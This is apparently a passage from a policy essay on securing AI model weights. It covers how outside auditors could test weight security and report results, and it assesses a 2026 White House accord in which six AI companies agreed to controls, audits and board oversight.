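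A small group should find it easier to keep an agreement because each member's failure is more visible and has a larger effect on the whole. Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that free-riding can make an agreement among several companies less likely. However, an agreement on weight security needs to include every developer with a model worth stealing, because thieves can target any developer left out to keep the group small.

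### Can an auditor check security without helping thieves?

An outside auditor can check much of the security around a developer's model weights while publishing almost nothing a thief could use. The auditor should work on the developer's computers in its offices and leave the detailed records there. An auditor that kept details of several developers' defences itself would become a target too, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that the danger is real.

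The audit could begin with a list of every place that holds the weights and every person or program that can read them. The auditor would compare this list with the company's automatic system logs, looking for copies and accounts the company missed. The auditor would then ask why particular people need access. Suppose 200 employees can read the weights and 10 of them have no good reason to. If the auditor checks 30 employees at random, it has about an 81% chance of picking at least one of the 10.

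Next, the auditor could try to steal a worthless file that the company has made as large as the real weights and protected in the same way. Starting with an ordinary employee's account, the auditor's team would try to copy the file to a computer outside the company. They would record how far they got and how long the company took to notice. Only a few people at the company should know about the test, so that the security staff don't prepare for it. METR's three-week attack on some of Anthropic's internal systems found new vulnerabilities, so outsiders can learn a lot from this kind of exercise.

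The public report could then be very short. It might state that in March an auditor tested the protection of all unreleased models against RAND's SL3, and that the company passed after fixing two serious weaknesses. Customers and officials would learn much more from this than from a promise to take security seriously. The company could keep the full report private and publish its cryptographic hash, so that a regulator who read the report later could check whether anyone had changed it.

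A failed audit is harder to publish because thieves could learn from it which company to attack. The auditor could inform the company's directors and a government agency immediately, then give the company a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to make repairs. If the company still failed, the auditor would publish the result without the reasons. This might still attract some thieves, but capable attackers already want the weights of leading models, and an audit puts little pressure on a company that can keep a failure secret forever.

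A team that audits a developer for three weeks can't imitate an intelligence agency that spends years recruiting an employee, so a pass would be better evidence of protection against criminals than against the most capable states. Somebody also has to pay for the audit. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that economists had largely neglected the enforcement of voluntary agreements. If each developer hires and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a government agency could assign the auditors.

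### What did six companies sign at the White House?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign.

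The one-page Accord asks each company for four layers of controls, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes:

- controls that monitor what models can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
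- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility of its measures becoming law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering this. For now, the Accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to PYMNTS, it carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

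The table compares the Accord with the conditions discussed above.

| Condition | How far the Accord meets it |
|---|---|
| Measurable duty | Partly: a company either has an auditor and a committee or it doesn't, but controls that work "as intended" could mean many things |
| Date | The reported terms include no date for appointing an auditor or finishing an audit |
| Verification | Partly: an outsider checks the controls, but there is no common auditor or test |
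| Responsible executive | Partly: senior executives signed and directors oversee the work, but no named person answers for security |
| Escalation after failure | Only inside the company, from the internal team or auditor to the board committee |
| Few participants | Yes, though some important developers are missing |
| Credible regulator | Weak: a law is possible, but no authority enforces the Accord |

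The Accord's reported terms concern what AI models might do more than who might steal them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the terms as internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models for dangerous abilities without checking how many people can copy the weights.

Since then, OpenAI's four outside assessments and Anthropic's arrangement with METR have probably satisfied the clause on auditors. But Anthropic had promised METR access more than two weeks before it signed the Accord, so the Accord probably had little to do with it. Neither shows whether the board committees are working or what the other four companies have done.

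### Should we expect the Accord to work?

The best argument for the Accord is that it gets bad news to people who can act on it. A security engineer's warning may stop at a manager who wants to launch on time. Under the Accord, an outside auditor reports to independent directors, who must make sure the company fixes the problem. If the directors ignored a written warning and someone then stole the model, they would struggle to explain themselves to shareholders or investigators. So even though the public never sees the report, it could make breaking a promise riskier for the company.

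The Accord also has advantages over the 2023 commitments. Those commitments provided for outside experts to test models and report flaws, but not to inspect how a company protected its weights. Under the Accord, an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work, and the companies could extend the audit to weight security. The signatories are few enough to watch each other, and Zuckerberg described the agreement as a starting point for standards across the industry. If the companies agree on a demanding test for weight security, lawmakers could later adopt it instead of writing their own. In an executive order signed the same day, Trump asked officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. That definition might help lawmakers decide which companies such a law would cover.

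Secrecy is the main reason to doubt that such a promise will hold. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of detection was enough to make the developer keep its promise. Suppose an auditor has a 50% chance of finding a broken promise, but only 40% of such findings reach anyone who would penalize the company. The chance of a penalty is then 20% (0.5 × 0.4), the total falls back to 35, and the developer breaks its promise. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but its members are directors of a company that may lose money by delaying a launch.

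The threat of a law is also uncertain. Trump still supports rapid AI development, and the companies can now cite the Accord as a reason not to regulate them. If lawmakers accept that argument, signing the Accord will have made regulation less likely and reduced the pressure to keep the promise. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't explain how it would work.

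The administration set a discouraging precedent by keeping its earlier framework for reviewing models private. This annoyed smaller developers, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Critics argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that policymakers need full access to the framework while they work on legislation. The same argument applies to audits under the Accord, since Congress can't judge whether voluntary checks are working without seeing any results.

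The Accord will probably lead companies to appoint auditors and committees, because this is cheap and directors or employees would notice if they didn't. It gives companies much less reason to pay for expensive weight-security measures that it doesn't specifically mention. The signatories could change this without waiting for a law by setting a date for a weight-security audit and letting the auditor publish whether they passed.
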